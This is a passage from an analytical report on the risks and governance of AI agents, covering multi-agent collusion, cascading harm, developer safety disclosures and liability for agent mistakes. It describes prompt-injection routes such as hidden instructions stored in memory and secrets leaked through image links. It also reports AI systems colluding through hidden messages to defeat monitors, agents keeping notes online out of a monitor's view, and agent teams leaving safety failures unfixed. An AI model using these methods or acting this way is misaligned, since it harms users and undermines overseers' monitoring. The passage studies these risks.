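**Conflict** arises between agents whose goals only partly overlap. One of the report's examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Suppose a town has ten restaurants with 20 tables each, enough for the 200 couples who want to eat out. If every couple's assistant tries to book at all ten restaurants, the first 20 assistants take all 200 tables and the other 180 couples get none. If the cancellations come too late, 180 tables stay empty. Each successful assistant did what its user wanted, so training assistants to be more faithful to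 their users would not fix the problem.

Hammond and colleagues cite Piatti and colleagues (2024), who tested 15 language models on a similar problem. Groups of agents had to share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution without exhausting it. Even the most advanced models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. Newer models may do better, but greater capability doesn't remove the incentive to take more than one's share. Hammond and colleagues warn that greater capability could make the outcome worse.

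**Collusion** is cooperation that other people have good reason not to want. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, and this increased margins by 28% in local markets with two competitors. Such algorithms can learn that high prices are profitable even if nobody programs them to collude. They are much simpler than today's agents. Like the RealPage case, this evidence concerns pricing software rather than assistants built on language models.

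Collusion could also defeat safety measures. OpenAI's fifth practice has one AI system monitor another, which works only if the monitor reports what it finds. Two systems might hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) highlights hidden messages, price fixing and the theft of other users' credentials from a paper that the UK regulators published that March. Researchers had seen all three in agents built on commercially available models, but only in simulations. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, the regulators' paper also found that one agent can fall under data protection, competition, financial and online safety law at once.

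Hammond and colleagues ask developers and researchers to test agents together and to build secure ways for agents to interact. They also recommend learning from financial regulators, who oversee markets where many algorithms interact. Google DeepMind's researchers had already raised the issue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*.

The report acknowledges that it almost entirely leaves out the benefits of many agents working together, such as helping people settle disputes. Some of its examples have simple remedies. For instance, charging a deposit for each restaurant reservation would make it expensive for an agent or a person to book tables in bulk.

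### Harm that spreads

Mohanty, the lead writer of India's national guidelines on AI governance, describes five levels at which an agent can do harm: the individual, the organisation, the nation, society, and relations between countries. Harm can spread from one level to another, though not always in that order.

His main example is an imaginary bank with three agents. The first checks new customers' identities, the second decides whether to lend to them, and the third moves the money. A foreign attacker finds a flaw in the first agent's procedure and uses it to open accounts in invented names. The lending agent trusts the identity check and approves credit, and the payment agent sends the money abroad. The attacker also copies customers' identity documents to foreign servers. Only the first agent has been compromised, and the other two do their jobs correctly with false information.

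By the time a person notices, the bank has lost money, customers have lost their privacy, and the authorities may need help from another country. But the paper doesn't show how likely the harm is to spread that far. Banks have long dealt with fraudsters who fool one department and exploit another's trust in it, and have ordinary defences, such as a second identity check before a large loan. Mohanty's main illustration of his framework is a hypothetical case, although he writes that the framework is "not a theoretical construct".

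He also quotes an industry leader's formula for the damage a chain of actions can do, "the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps". This gives the average number of errors. It does not give the chance that something goes wrong, or the damage, which depends on what the error does and whether anybody can undo it.

The interviews are the paper's most useful evidence. Mohanty lists 15 interviewees at 11 organisations, including nine who worked for Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI or Salesforce. He did not attach names to their remarks, which let them speak more freely but makes the remarks hard to check. They disagreed about basic facts, with one executive saying that agents were already setting their own goals and another interviewee saying that humans were "very much in charge". Signal's Udbhav Tiwari was also on the list, so Mohanty's concerns about access may not be independent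 of the Hamburg talk.

Mohanty recommends new risk assessments, voluntary commitments by developers and major deployers, technical standards, records of what agents do, more control for users, and international coordination. He defends voluntary commitments as the most practical start while companies still disagree about safeguards. A senior researcher he interviewed dismissed such commitments as "trust me bro", so Mohanty wants independent bodies to check that companies keep their promises.

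His proposal for records would have an agent log every step and link each entry cryptographically to the one before, so that nobody could alter the sequence undetected. Investigators at the bank could then trace the stolen money back to the faulty identity check. On a personal device, however, a full log would include what the agent read in the user's messages, calendar and bank account, which would be close to the kind of record that Tiwari and Whittaker object to in Recall. A log of only which apps the agent opened and when would expose less, but it might not show an investigator which hidden instruction had hijacked the agent.

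## Which risks each side covers and which it leaves out

The table below compares four documents by developers with the papers by Chan and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues. It omits the policy reports, because most of them study one or two risks in depth and would look narrow for that reason alone. Each cell follows a rule that a reader can apply again:

- **Central:** the abstract (or the opening section, if there is no abstract) names the risk as a main concern, or roughly half or more of the text under some heading is about the risk or a remedy for it.
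- **Mentioned:** the risk has no such prominence, but at least one sentence says that agents, or the measures used to control them, could cause it or make it worse.
- **Absent:** neither applies.

Footnotes and appendices count, but reference lists and links to related pages do not. Each passage counts under the risk it describes, whatever term it uses, so Google's example of an agent emailing the wrong Mike counts as an error even though it appears under "misalignment". An attack on somebody else's agent counts as prompt injection, not misuse.

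| Risk | Shavit and colleagues (OpenAI, 2023) | Díaz and colleagues (Google, 2025) | Anthropic (2025) | Anthropic (2026) | Chan and colleagues (2023) | Mitchell and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Central | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Prompt injection | Mentioned | Central | Central | Central | Absent | Mentioned |
| Error | Central | Central | Central | Central | Mentioned | Central |
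| Misalignment | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned |
| Systemic harm | Central | Absent | Absent | Absent | Central | Mentioned |
| Concentration of power | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent | Central | Mentioned |
| Labour displacement | Central | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned |
| Privacy | Mentioned | Central | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central |
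| Diffused responsibility | Central | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Central | Mentioned |
| Loss of human control | Central | Central | Central | Central | Central | Central |

Some cells were hard to rate. Mitchell and colleagues have a heading for sustainability, and carbon emissions are a good example of harm that builds up slowly. But they attribute the emissions to the underlying models rather than to what agents do, so the cell for systemic harm is marked "mentioned". Under security, they discuss attacks and leaks in general and give hijacking one sentence. A reader who counted every security breach as prompt injection would mark the prompt injection cell "central".

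The table shows how prominent each risk is in a document, but a prominent risk can still be covered in little depth. OpenAI's white paper and the Hugging Face paper are the only two documents that touch on all ten risks, so the complaint that developers leave out systemic harm, concentration of power and labour displacement doesn't apply to every developer. It fits Google's guide and both Anthropic posts much better, because they leave out all three. All six documents make human control central, but they don't all mean the same kind of control.

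### Systemic harm and jobs

Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI and Chan and colleagues both have a section on systemic harm, but they describe rather different harms. Chan and colleagues worry about the combined effect of many small decisions that each look harmless, such as setting rents or recommending videos. Shavit and colleagues mostly describe competitive pressure, where firms rush to adopt agents because their rivals have, and shared faults, such as every copy of a loan chatbot stopping on the same morning. The chatbot failure would be sudden, and so easier to notice than a slow rise in rents. Shavit and colleagues come closest to Chan and colleagues when they suggest that agents trained on similar data might all suppress the same news article or repeat the same stereotype.

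The white paper says who should carry out most of its seven practices, but it mostly leaves open who should deal with the indirect impacts. A company could follow all seven and still join the adoption race, which is one of those impacts.

Anthropic's five principles of 2025 don't clearly cover harms to people other than the user. An assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town would leave other diners without one, yet it could satisfy all five principles. Its user could approve the plan, see every booking and cancel at any time, and the assistant could do what the user wanted, leak nothing and resist every attacker. The principle about human values might be stretched to cover the other diners, but Anthropic discusses it only in terms of what the user wanted.

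OpenAI's 2023 paper gives labour displacement its own heading, while Chan and colleagues, writing the same year, don't discuss it as a harm. This reverses the expected pattern, in which academics see the risk and developers miss it. Chan and colleagues write that companies will deploy more agentic systems because automation is profitable, but they don't address what happens to the people whose work it replaces. Mitchell and colleagues mention job losses under assistiveness and equity.

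### Concentration of power

As part of their argument that agents would strengthen the "coding elite", Chan and colleagues cite evidence that industry has produced most large-scale machine-learning results in recent years. They also think enlarging a system is in some sense easier than finding a fundamental new idea, which would favour the companies that can afford to do it.

OpenAI's white paper touches on power twice. Shavit and colleagues warn that governments, especially authoritarian ones, could use the monitoring of agents to centralise control. They also note that large firms can afford to run more agents than small ones, and may have private data to train their own. Both points are reasonable, but neither addresses the power of companies that supply the models, such as OpenAI itself.

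Google's guide doesn't discuss concentration of power. Anthropic comes close in 2026, when it recommends open standards for connecting agents to other software. It says these keep companies competing on quality and safety, "rather than on who controls the integrations". Anthropic had created one such standard, the Model Context Protocol, and then donated it to a foundation. Open standards would partly address concentration of power, but Anthropic doesn't state the problem, so the cell is marked "absent".

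Staufer and colleagues point out that when nearly all agents depend on three families of models, one supplier's price rise, outage or drop in safety can affect many products at once. Most of the agents' customers would have no say in it. A developer could address this practical risk in ordinary product guidance, for instance by telling deployers how to keep a second supplier ready, without taking a political position.

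### What developers described in more detail

Developers are far more specific about hijacking. Díaz and colleagues explain that current language models have no rigorous way to separate a user's instructions from text the agent has read, because both reach the model in the same prompt. They then trace an attack through the parts of an agent. For example, if an agent summarises a document that contains a hidden instruction and stores the instruction in its memory as a fact, the instruction could affect an unrelated task after the user has forgotten the document.

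An attacker can also extract a secret without getting the agent to send a message. The agent's reply includes a picture link whose web address contains the secret, and the user's app delivers the secret to the attacker when it tries to load the picture. A company needs both to check links and to isolate the agent's memory, because each defence addresses a different problem. Mitchell and colleagues recognise that attackers can hijack agents, but they offer nothing this detailed. Google DeepMind (2025) went further and announced a separate white paper on defending its Gemini models against such attacks.

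This contrast applies only to academic papers about the social effects of agents. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, looked at 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins. They describe an academic security field that works mainly on automatic defences, including ways to detect injected instructions. Academics had studied hijacking at length, but they were mostly not the same academics who wrote about power and society.

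Wang and colleagues find a bigger gap in research on user approval. Fifteen of the 21 products ask the user to approve actions as the agent works, but only five of the papers study this. Researchers have also proposed two methods that none of the products use. One labels each piece of data by how far the agent should trust it (eight papers), and the other has a model check each action against the user's original request (five papers). Wang and colleagues conclude that academics neglect the methods companies use.

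The paper's count supports only part of that conclusion. Letting users write rules for the agent is the most-studied method, with 13 papers, and 14 of the products offer it. The paper also treats the popularity of approval prompts as evidence that human participation is reliable. Human participation may be reliable, but a company might also choose approval prompts because they are cheap to build or let it blame the user afterwards.

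Wang and colleagues are more convincing about the burden that approval prompts place on users. A request to reorganise one part of a program can produce dozens of prompts, and they cite research in which people clicked through more than 90% of certain browser security warnings. OpenAI's 2023 paper raised the same concern, warning that hurried reviewers could become a "rubber stamp", and asked whether a minimum review time would help. Chan and colleagues treat a human in the loop as something that makes a system's impact less direct, and don't consider that the human may approve actions without reading them.

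Developers also wrote more about whether automatic monitoring can be trusted. Besides the risk that one attack hijacks both an agent and its monitor, Shavit and colleagues point to an economic problem. If the model that runs the agent also checks everything the agent writes, the computing cost may double, and it rises further if the monitor writes out its own reasoning. A smaller monitor costs less but may miss things a larger agent does. Deployers who compete on price therefore have a reason to monitor less.

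Developers also ask how a monitor would catch an agent that stores notes on the internet and retrieves them in a later session, when its user assumes it is starting afresh. Chan and colleagues concentrate on what people can learn before a system is in wide use, and Mitchell and colleagues don't examine how the overrides and verification they call for might fail. Hammond and colleagues did consider how monitoring could fail, in their work on collusion between AI systems, but several members of that group worked for developers.

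### What companies publish about their agents

A document can discuss a risk well while the company behind it publishes nothing about how its products perform. The two agent indexes bear on this. Casper and colleagues searched the web, research papers and lists of agents between August 2024 and January 2025, and recorded 33 kinds of information about each of 67 systems. They sent drafts to the developers for correction, and 36% replied. The shares with public safety information were low:

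- 13 systems (19.4%) had a published safety policy.
- 5 (7.5%) had published internal safety evaluations.
- 6 (9%) had published outside safety evaluations.

By contrast, developers had published documentation for 47 of the systems (70.1%) and code for 33 (49.3%). They were evidently much more willing to describe their agents than their safety testing.

Staufer and colleagues studied fewer agents in more depth. They began with 95 candidates and kept 30 that were capable, available to the public, usable without programming skill, and important by some measure, such as having a developer worth at least $1 billion. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public sources as of 31 December 2025, and a second person reviewed each entry. The team gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. Just under a quarter responded, and only four of 30 made substantive comments.

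Developers referred to a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for half of the 30 agents, and the team found no framework for ten. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents. The team documented outside testing for three agents and found no information about it for 23. Developers reported capability test results for nine agents, often ones with no published safety evaluation.

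The two audits' samples differ too much to show a trend in published safety policies, even though the figure was 19% in the first audit and 50% in the second, a year later. The earlier audit included 18 academic projects, while the later one selected prominent commercial products, whose makers are more likely to have a policy department. A reference to a company's general framework is also easier to find than a policy for a particular agent. Outside testing hardly differed, at 9% and 10%, which is more striking given the later audit's tilt towards large companies. The counts are small, though, and one more tested agent in the later audit would have raised its figure by over three percentage points.

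The later audit also shows how much developers differ in what they report about safety. It found information in all eight safety fields for Anthropic's Claude Code, but in only one for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI. For business platforms, 66% of the safety fields were empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Business platforms tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates, and several leave customers to set up guardrails. The four developer documents in the table come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which are among the companies that report most about safety, so the table probably makes the industry as a whole look better than it is.

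Neither audit can show that a company did no testing, which is why Staufer and colleagues distinguish "none found" from "none". They also recorded information about the agent but not the model inside it, so a company could publish a long safety report on its model and still have empty fields. That choice is reasonable, but it means that a company with an empty field may have done safety work privately or published it in a report on the model.

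Counting the agents that have their own safety report takes some judgement. Staufer and colleagues list four in their findings (ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), but in a case study later in the paper they say that only two have one.

A filled field may also mean little. Casper and colleagues declined to score developers partly because they worried that companies would publish token documents to look good in an index. Counting policies doesn't separate serious ones from those that only make promises. The headline figures also don't include which risks a company tested for, so readers can't use them to determine whether developers neglect systemic harm in particular.

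### Why the accounts differ

Each document's purpose explains much of what it covers and leaves out. Díaz and colleagues wrote for people who have to secure an agent, and they end most stages of their description with questions for those readers, such as how the agent keeps one user's memory separate from another's. They leave out effects on the labour market, which those readers can't control. Google DeepMind's book-length 2024 report covered jobs and unequal access, so their omission from the security guide doesn't mean that everyone at Google had overlooked them. If the gaps came only from a company's outlook, its documents should be more alike than these are.

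A related explanation is that companies divide subjects between papers, so it would be unfair to judge any of them by a single document. When Shavit and colleagues discuss testing models for dangerous capabilities, they refer to OpenAI's separate Preparedness work. On jobs, they cite a study of language models and the labour market co-written by Tyna Eloundou and Pamela Mishkin, who also worked on the white paper. Anthropic's 2026 post refers readers to its constitution for Claude, its research on how people use agents, and its submission to NIST.

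But this defence works only if another paper covers the missing subject and readers can find it. Google's guide doesn't cite the DeepMind report, and neither Anthropic post directs readers to anything on jobs or the concentration of power. A firm that relied only on these documents could build an agent carefully and never learn that such harms were under discussion, though one sentence and a reference would have been enough to inform it.

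Commercial interest is harder to assess, because companies rarely state it as a motive. If it shapes their accounts, we would expect developers to stress risks that their products can fix and avoid risks that come from their own success. The row on concentration of power fits this pattern well, since a model supplier has little to gain from explaining why the world might depend on it too much.

Commercial motive explains other rows less well. OpenAI warned about job losses and about firms adopting unreliable agents under pressure, and neither warning helps to sell agents. Anthropic tells customers that its defences against prompt injection are not a guarantee. Customers might discover this anyway, and the warning may protect Anthropic, but by that standard almost anything a company writes would count as evidence of self-interest. Mitchell and colleagues, who sell no rival frontier model,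 also say almost nothing about concentration of power. Developers' silence on it is therefore weak evidence of a commercial motive, though the motive is plausible.

Outside authors have incentives too. Wang and colleagues, for example, want more attention for their field, and they argue in their paper that it deserves more. In the 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues, two authors acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy, the Effective Ventures Foundation or Longview Philanthropy, all of which have supported work on risks from advanced AI. This funding may have something to do with the paper's discussion of systems that seek power, though the paper also cites experiments as evidence for that risk and is mostly about other things.

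Access probably explains more than money does about which side covers hijacking and approval fatigue. A company that runs an agent can see the attacks on it and count how often users click "approve". An academic usually can't, and in February 2023 there were few widely used agents to attack. This lack of access can explain why Chan and colleagues left out prompt injection. But studying who gains power when agents spread doesn't require a company's private logs, so lack of access can't explain why three of the four developer documents left out concentration of power.

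## Who answers when an agent causes harm

People found it hard to assign responsibility for harm done by computers long before anyone sold AI agents. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for such harm. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, asked how machine learning had changed those barriers.

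### Many hands

The barrier most relevant to agents is "many hands". When many people contribute to a harmful system, Nissenbaum wrote, "it may not be obvious who is to blame". She found that a software company may have no one responsible for every decision, and that separate groups of engineers write separate parts of the program. The program also depends on other companies' programs and on hardware, any of which can fail.

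With machine learning, more people may share responsibility for a harm. Suppose a bank's model turns down good borrowers from one neighbourhood. The fault could lie with the people who decided what the model should predict, those who chose its data, or those who picked the version with the best average accuracy. The bank may also have started from a model that another company released for general use without saying what it was unsuitable for. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such a harm as a solvable technical challenge, but a rejected borrower can't do it alone.

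Nissenbaum's other barriers to accountability are that developers can treat errors as unavoidable bugs, blame the computer as if it could be at fault, and own software while disclaiming liability for it in the terms of service. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. Its developers could excuse each missed tumour as part of the expected 6%, even though people chose to accept that error rate.

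The paper adds a newer excuse, blaming the user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. Agents make this easier because an approval button records that someone approved the action.

Cooper and colleagues also separate liability from accountability. A liable party compensates the victim, while an accountable party comes forward to answer for what it did. A company could refund a customer without ever explaining what went wrong, which would leave the next customer no safer.

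### The responsibility gap

Chan and colleagues take the term "responsibility gap" from Goetze (2022) and use it to mean the distance between engineers and the outcomes of the autonomous systems they design. The engineers can be identified, but they are far removed from the people their systems affect. Chan and colleagues report Goetze's conclusion that human designers must be held accountable no matter how autonomous the system is.

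The law article *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) uses the term for a more serious problem, citing a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias on machines that learn. An agent's independence hides the human choices behind its actions, and the agent can't bear responsibility itself, so the victim may have nobody to hold responsible.

Chan and colleagues hold that a system's agency never shifts blame away from people, but this rule doesn't settle which people to blame. They also point to economic incentives and company cultures, which adds managers and investors to the people who could be blamed.

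Their comparison with an employer liable for negligent hiring has a similar limit, because it covers only careless employers. The law also holds a company liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs, even if it chose and supervised them well. A rule like that for agents would close more of the gap.

### The plane ticket

In an example from the white paper by Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI, an agent sent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake buys a plane ticket to Japan instead, and each of the four parties involved can argue that it was not at fault.

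The model developer can say that every model makes mistakes, and that the deployer connected this one to a credit card. The deployer can say that customers wanted an assistant that didn't keep asking for approval. The user can say that the company sold her the agent for shopping. The airline can say that it received a valid order and payment.

Each of these replies has some merit, but any of the four parties could have prevented the purchase, so asking who caused the loss doesn't narrow the list. Each party also has less reason to pay for a safeguard if it expects another to have one.

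If nobody decides who is responsible, the user pays because the charge is already on her card. Shavit and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, a party may be held responsible for something it could not reasonably have prevented. They cite Madeleine Clare Elish's work on "moral crumple zones", her term for people who absorb the blame for an automated system's failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

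### What OpenAI proposed and what it left open

Shavit and colleagues want "at least one human entity" to be accountable for every "uncompensated direct harm" that an agent causes. The term "human entity" includes companies but not an AI system alone. Their reason is mainly economic, which is that somebody who expects to answer for a harm has an incentive to prevent it.

OpenAI's "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" calls for society to agree on baseline practices for developers, deployers and users, and offers seven candidates. After an accident, investigators could ask who had departed from the agreed practices in a way that let the harm happen. For example, if those practices included an approval step and the deployer of a shopping agent had skipped it, the deployer would probably be responsible.

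This method doesn't fully achieve the aim. If all the parties follow the agreed practices and the agent still buys the ticket, nobody is accountable under the method, although the user has lost just as much money. To cover every direct harm, society would also need a rule for accidents in which nobody was careless.

The white paper doesn't set a rule for who is responsible when an agent causes harm. It distinguishes between developer, deployer and user, but this division is "not intended to establish a prescriptive framework for allocation of responsibility". The right allocation may depend on the product. If a hospital uses an agent to make diagnoses, more responsibility may fall on the doctor, who is the user. If a company sells the same agent to the public as a personal diagnostic tool, perhaps more should fall on the company.

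The paper also leaves aside how companies that share a role should split its duties. OpenAI has a stake in that question because it shares the deployer's role in the paper's example of a scheduling assistant.

Shavit and colleagues aim to have somebody accountable for "direct" harms, an aim that leaves out many indirect ones. A programmer who loses her job because many firms adopted coding agents has not been harmed by any one agent's mistake, and neither has a firm that feels forced to use an unreliable agent because its rivals do. This omission matters most for the slow, society-wide harms that concern Chan and colleagues.

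OpenAI did not underplay diffused responsibility. Its paper gives the cheesecake example in the introduction and lists the model developer first among the parties that could have prevented the loss. The paper later suggests that a data-centre operator might bear some responsibility if it could have stopped the harm and didn't. A fairer complaint is that OpenAI described the problem well but left others to solve it. The solution was not obvious, though, and more than two years later Mohanty still found no settled framework for allocating liability among the companies behind an agent.

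### Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face

The charge succeeds against Anthropic's five principles of 2025. They might well have prevented the purchase, because they favour human approval for consequential actions. But the user could have approved the agent's whole 20-item plan, with the flight listed as item 14. The principles don't address whether she would then bear the loss, or whether the company should have made the flight stand out.

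The four components in Anthropic's 2026 follow-up help an engineer find the fault, but they don't determine who should pay for the harm. A short guide to building agents doesn't need a theory of liability, but a company that recommends approval steps should at least consider how those steps shift blame towards the user. Google goes a little further in its guide, where it calls for every agent to have well-defined human controllers. This identifies who is allowed to give an agent orders, but that person isn't always the one who should compensate a stranger the agent harms.

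The Hugging Face paper, one of the best-known outside critiques, also has little on the subject, and OpenAI's document is stronger on this risk. Accountability is not among the paper's 14 values, and it mentions responsibility only in passing. Its proposed ban wouldn't help the cheesecake buyer, because an agent can buy a ticket with a payment function its developer supplied, without writing any code of its own.

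### Can the law of human agents help?

The common law of agency has long governed people who act on behalf of others. In *Governing AI Agents*, a law review article with the same title as Mohanty's paper, Noam Kolt (2026) of the Hebrew University combines it with the economic theory of principals and agents. The economic theory explains why delegation goes wrong, and the common law offers principles for dealing with it.

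Kolt identifies problems of information, authority, loyalty and delegation. In one of his examples, a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user may not know what the agent is doing. The instruction doesn't settle which methods are allowed, when the agent must ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents.

The plane ticket is mainly a problem of authority. A human assistant sent out for baking supplies would clearly have no permission to buy a flight. Under ordinary agency law, the employer might still have to honour the purchase if she had led the airline to believe the assistant was authorised, but she could then try to recover the money from the assistant. She could not recover it from an AI agent, which has no money and cannot be sued.

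Kolt argues that the conventional solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on AI agents. These agents can make decisions that are impossible to interpret, and they act at a speed and scale that human agents cannot match. A homeowner can inspect a builder's work each evening, but an AI agent might make thousands of decisions in a day. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support inclusivity, visibility and liability.

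In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026), a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, think it is a mistake to apply the rules for human agents directly to software. They use agency law to identify harms, and look for ways to prevent them through software design. Much online commerce already runs through APIs, which let one program make requests of another, so an airline could build its API to reject an agent's booking unless the traveller had confirmed it.

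They also want developers to train agents in duties of loyalty and to give users explanations that help them prevent or reverse mistakes. They point out that mistaken purchases are an old problem in distance selling, which suggests that some existing law is still relevant to agents. Better interfaces would reduce the number of unwanted tickets, but someone would still have to pay for the rest.

One case they cite shows that a claim can succeed even when several parties may have contributed to the harm. Air Canada was held liable after its customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer. The passenger didn't have to find out which engineer or supplier had made the mistake. But the cheesecake agent works for the buyer, not the seller as Air Canada's chatbot did, so the airline in that example can plausibly say that it did nothing wrong.

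Mukherjee and Chang consider an agent that creates other agents. A user asks "CreatorBot" for a report on market trends, which is a lawful request. CreatorBot launches several "ScraperBots" that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The bots can't be sued, and their autonomy shields the people behind them. The user can say that she asked only for a report, and the developer can say that it made a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

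Their solution is for a court to gather evidence of what the agent was pursuing, what it could predict, and what safeguards it had. These would stand in for intent, foresight and reasonable care, and help the court trace fault back to people. The court would also map how the people, companies and systems affected one another. In the plane ticket case, the evidence might show that the agent had the price information but no spending limit. The missing limit would suggest that the deployer was at fault. But this method still relies on finding fault, so it has the same difficulty as OpenAI's baseline when everyone took reasonable care.

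### Negligence and strict liability

Under **negligence**, a party pays for harm if it failed to take reasonable care, while under **strict liability** it pays for certain harms even if it was careful. The example of the unwanted ticket shows how the two rules divide the loss, though real disputes of this kind might be decided under contract or consumer law, because negligence law often gives limited protection against purely financial loss.

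Suppose the agent makes this mistake once in 10,000 shopping trips and the ticket costs $1,500. The expected loss is 15 cents a trip. A confirmation screen would prevent the mistake but would cost something in customers' time and abandoned purchases. A well-known economic test treats the deployer as careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss.

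If the screen costs 5 cents a trip, leaving it out is careless, and the deployer owes the user $1,500. If it costs 20 cents, leaving it out is reasonable. If nobody else was careless, the user then bears the loss, and OpenAI's aim of having somebody accountable for every direct harm is not met.

If the deployer is strictly liable, it pays in both cases. It still has a reason to add the screen if it costs 5 cents, because it saves 15 cents. If the screen costs 20 cents, the deployer would do better to leave it out, compensate the occasional victim, and raise its price by about 15 cents a trip. The two rules encourage the same precaution here, but strict liability spreads the remaining losses among all the customers instead of leaving one of them with a $1,500 ticket.

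Strict liability also makes the user's case easier to prove. Under negligence, she would need evidence of the agent's error rate and of what a confirmation screen would have cost. The deployer probably holds that evidence, and the audits found that companies publish little about their agents' safety testing. Under strict liability, she would mainly have to show that the agent bought something she hadn't asked for.

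Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for a range of harms to which many people contribute. They would place it on whoever is best positioned to prevent the harm, so that victims no longer bear the "bad luck". For the plane ticket, that is probably the deployer, which controls how the agent spends money. For a dangerous flaw in the model itself, it might be the developer. Lawmakers would still have to decide who is liable, but they could do so once for each kind of product, so victims would not have to argue the question after every accident.

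There are reasonable objections to strict liability. A user who knows that somebody else will pay may approve purchases without looking. Courts could reduce compensation for users who are partly at fault, so that one who was 30% at fault would recover $1,050 of the $1,500 loss. That would bring back some of the argument about blame, though with less at stake. Strict liability could also favour large companies, which can absorb a run of claims more easily than a small app maker. And it would achieve little if deployers could escape it through their terms of service, which is the last of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability.

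### When software agents leave safety to one another

"Diffusion of responsibility" has another meaning in social psychology. People who would help in an emergency if they were alone may do nothing when others are present. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents that would prevent a harm on their own similarly fail to prevent it in a team.

How software behaves is a separate question from who should answer for the result. The plane ticket involves one agent and four parties who can blame one another. In the main experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, nine agents worked on one task, but they all used the same model and shared a workspace. If a hospital had set up such a team and patients had suffered, there would have been no long chain of companies to investigate.

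The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders who could not talk to one another. They repeated the tests with five models, all made by Anthropic. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic and its fellowship programme supported the study, so this evidence of a weakness in the company's models comes partly from the company.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. They had to choose between safety and cost, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would bring the average to $1,445.

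With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program, missing about 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

More capable models did not always have bigger gaps. In another task, the agents built a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles and had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. Only 45 of the articles were reliable, so any full list had to include at least five false ones. This made the target of 5% misinformation impossible to meet, even for agents that ignored page views, but the same limit applied to both single agents and teams.

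The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, whose requests ranged from managing waste at a car plant to evading sanctions. Another model scored the proposals for ethics. Teams running on Opus 4.1 scored clearly worse than a single agent. There were some gaps between teams and single agents with Opus 4.7, and smaller ones with the other models.

To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had a model read the transcripts. In the sepsis task, the model recorded whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. Agents that noticed a problem sometimes said that another agent should fix it, or argued that it didn't need fixing.

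Across all five models, the single agent's sepsis program scored 24 points higher on safety than the team's. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which suggests that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap. For the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and that result was statistically uncertain. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviours, so neither figure proves what caused the gap.

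They then tried to make the teams safer. The table shows how many points several arrangements gained over the ordinary team, averaged across the models:

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

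The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole program and authorized to change any file. The safety document was a set of requirements the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Using both was the most reliable remedy. The lead alone worked well on the sepsis task but made almost no difference on the news task. The document seemed to work by making the agents more cautious, since it didn't lead them to test the sepsis program more often.

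Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. Making one agent responsible and giving it the power to act on that responsibility had more effect.

OpenAI wants at least one party to be accountable. A software safety lead resembles such a party, but it can't compensate a patient or explain itself to a court. The finding that a safety lead could help might still matter to people's liability. A company that later deployed a team of agents without one might find it harder to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

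The two kinds of diffusion could also occur together. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website, argues that emerging rules on agent liability assume a single agent. But one agent may now divide a request among specialised agents built by different companies. Each agent might leave the safety check to the others, and each company could then blame the rest. Appointing a safety lead would be harder in such a system because an airline, for example, is unlikely to let another company's agent rewrite its booking software.

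## Human control in use and in incidents

Human control is meant to prevent agents from causing harm, while liability rules apply afterward. Developers and their critics fear different kinds of loss of control, and a remedy for one kind may not address another.

### Three fears about control

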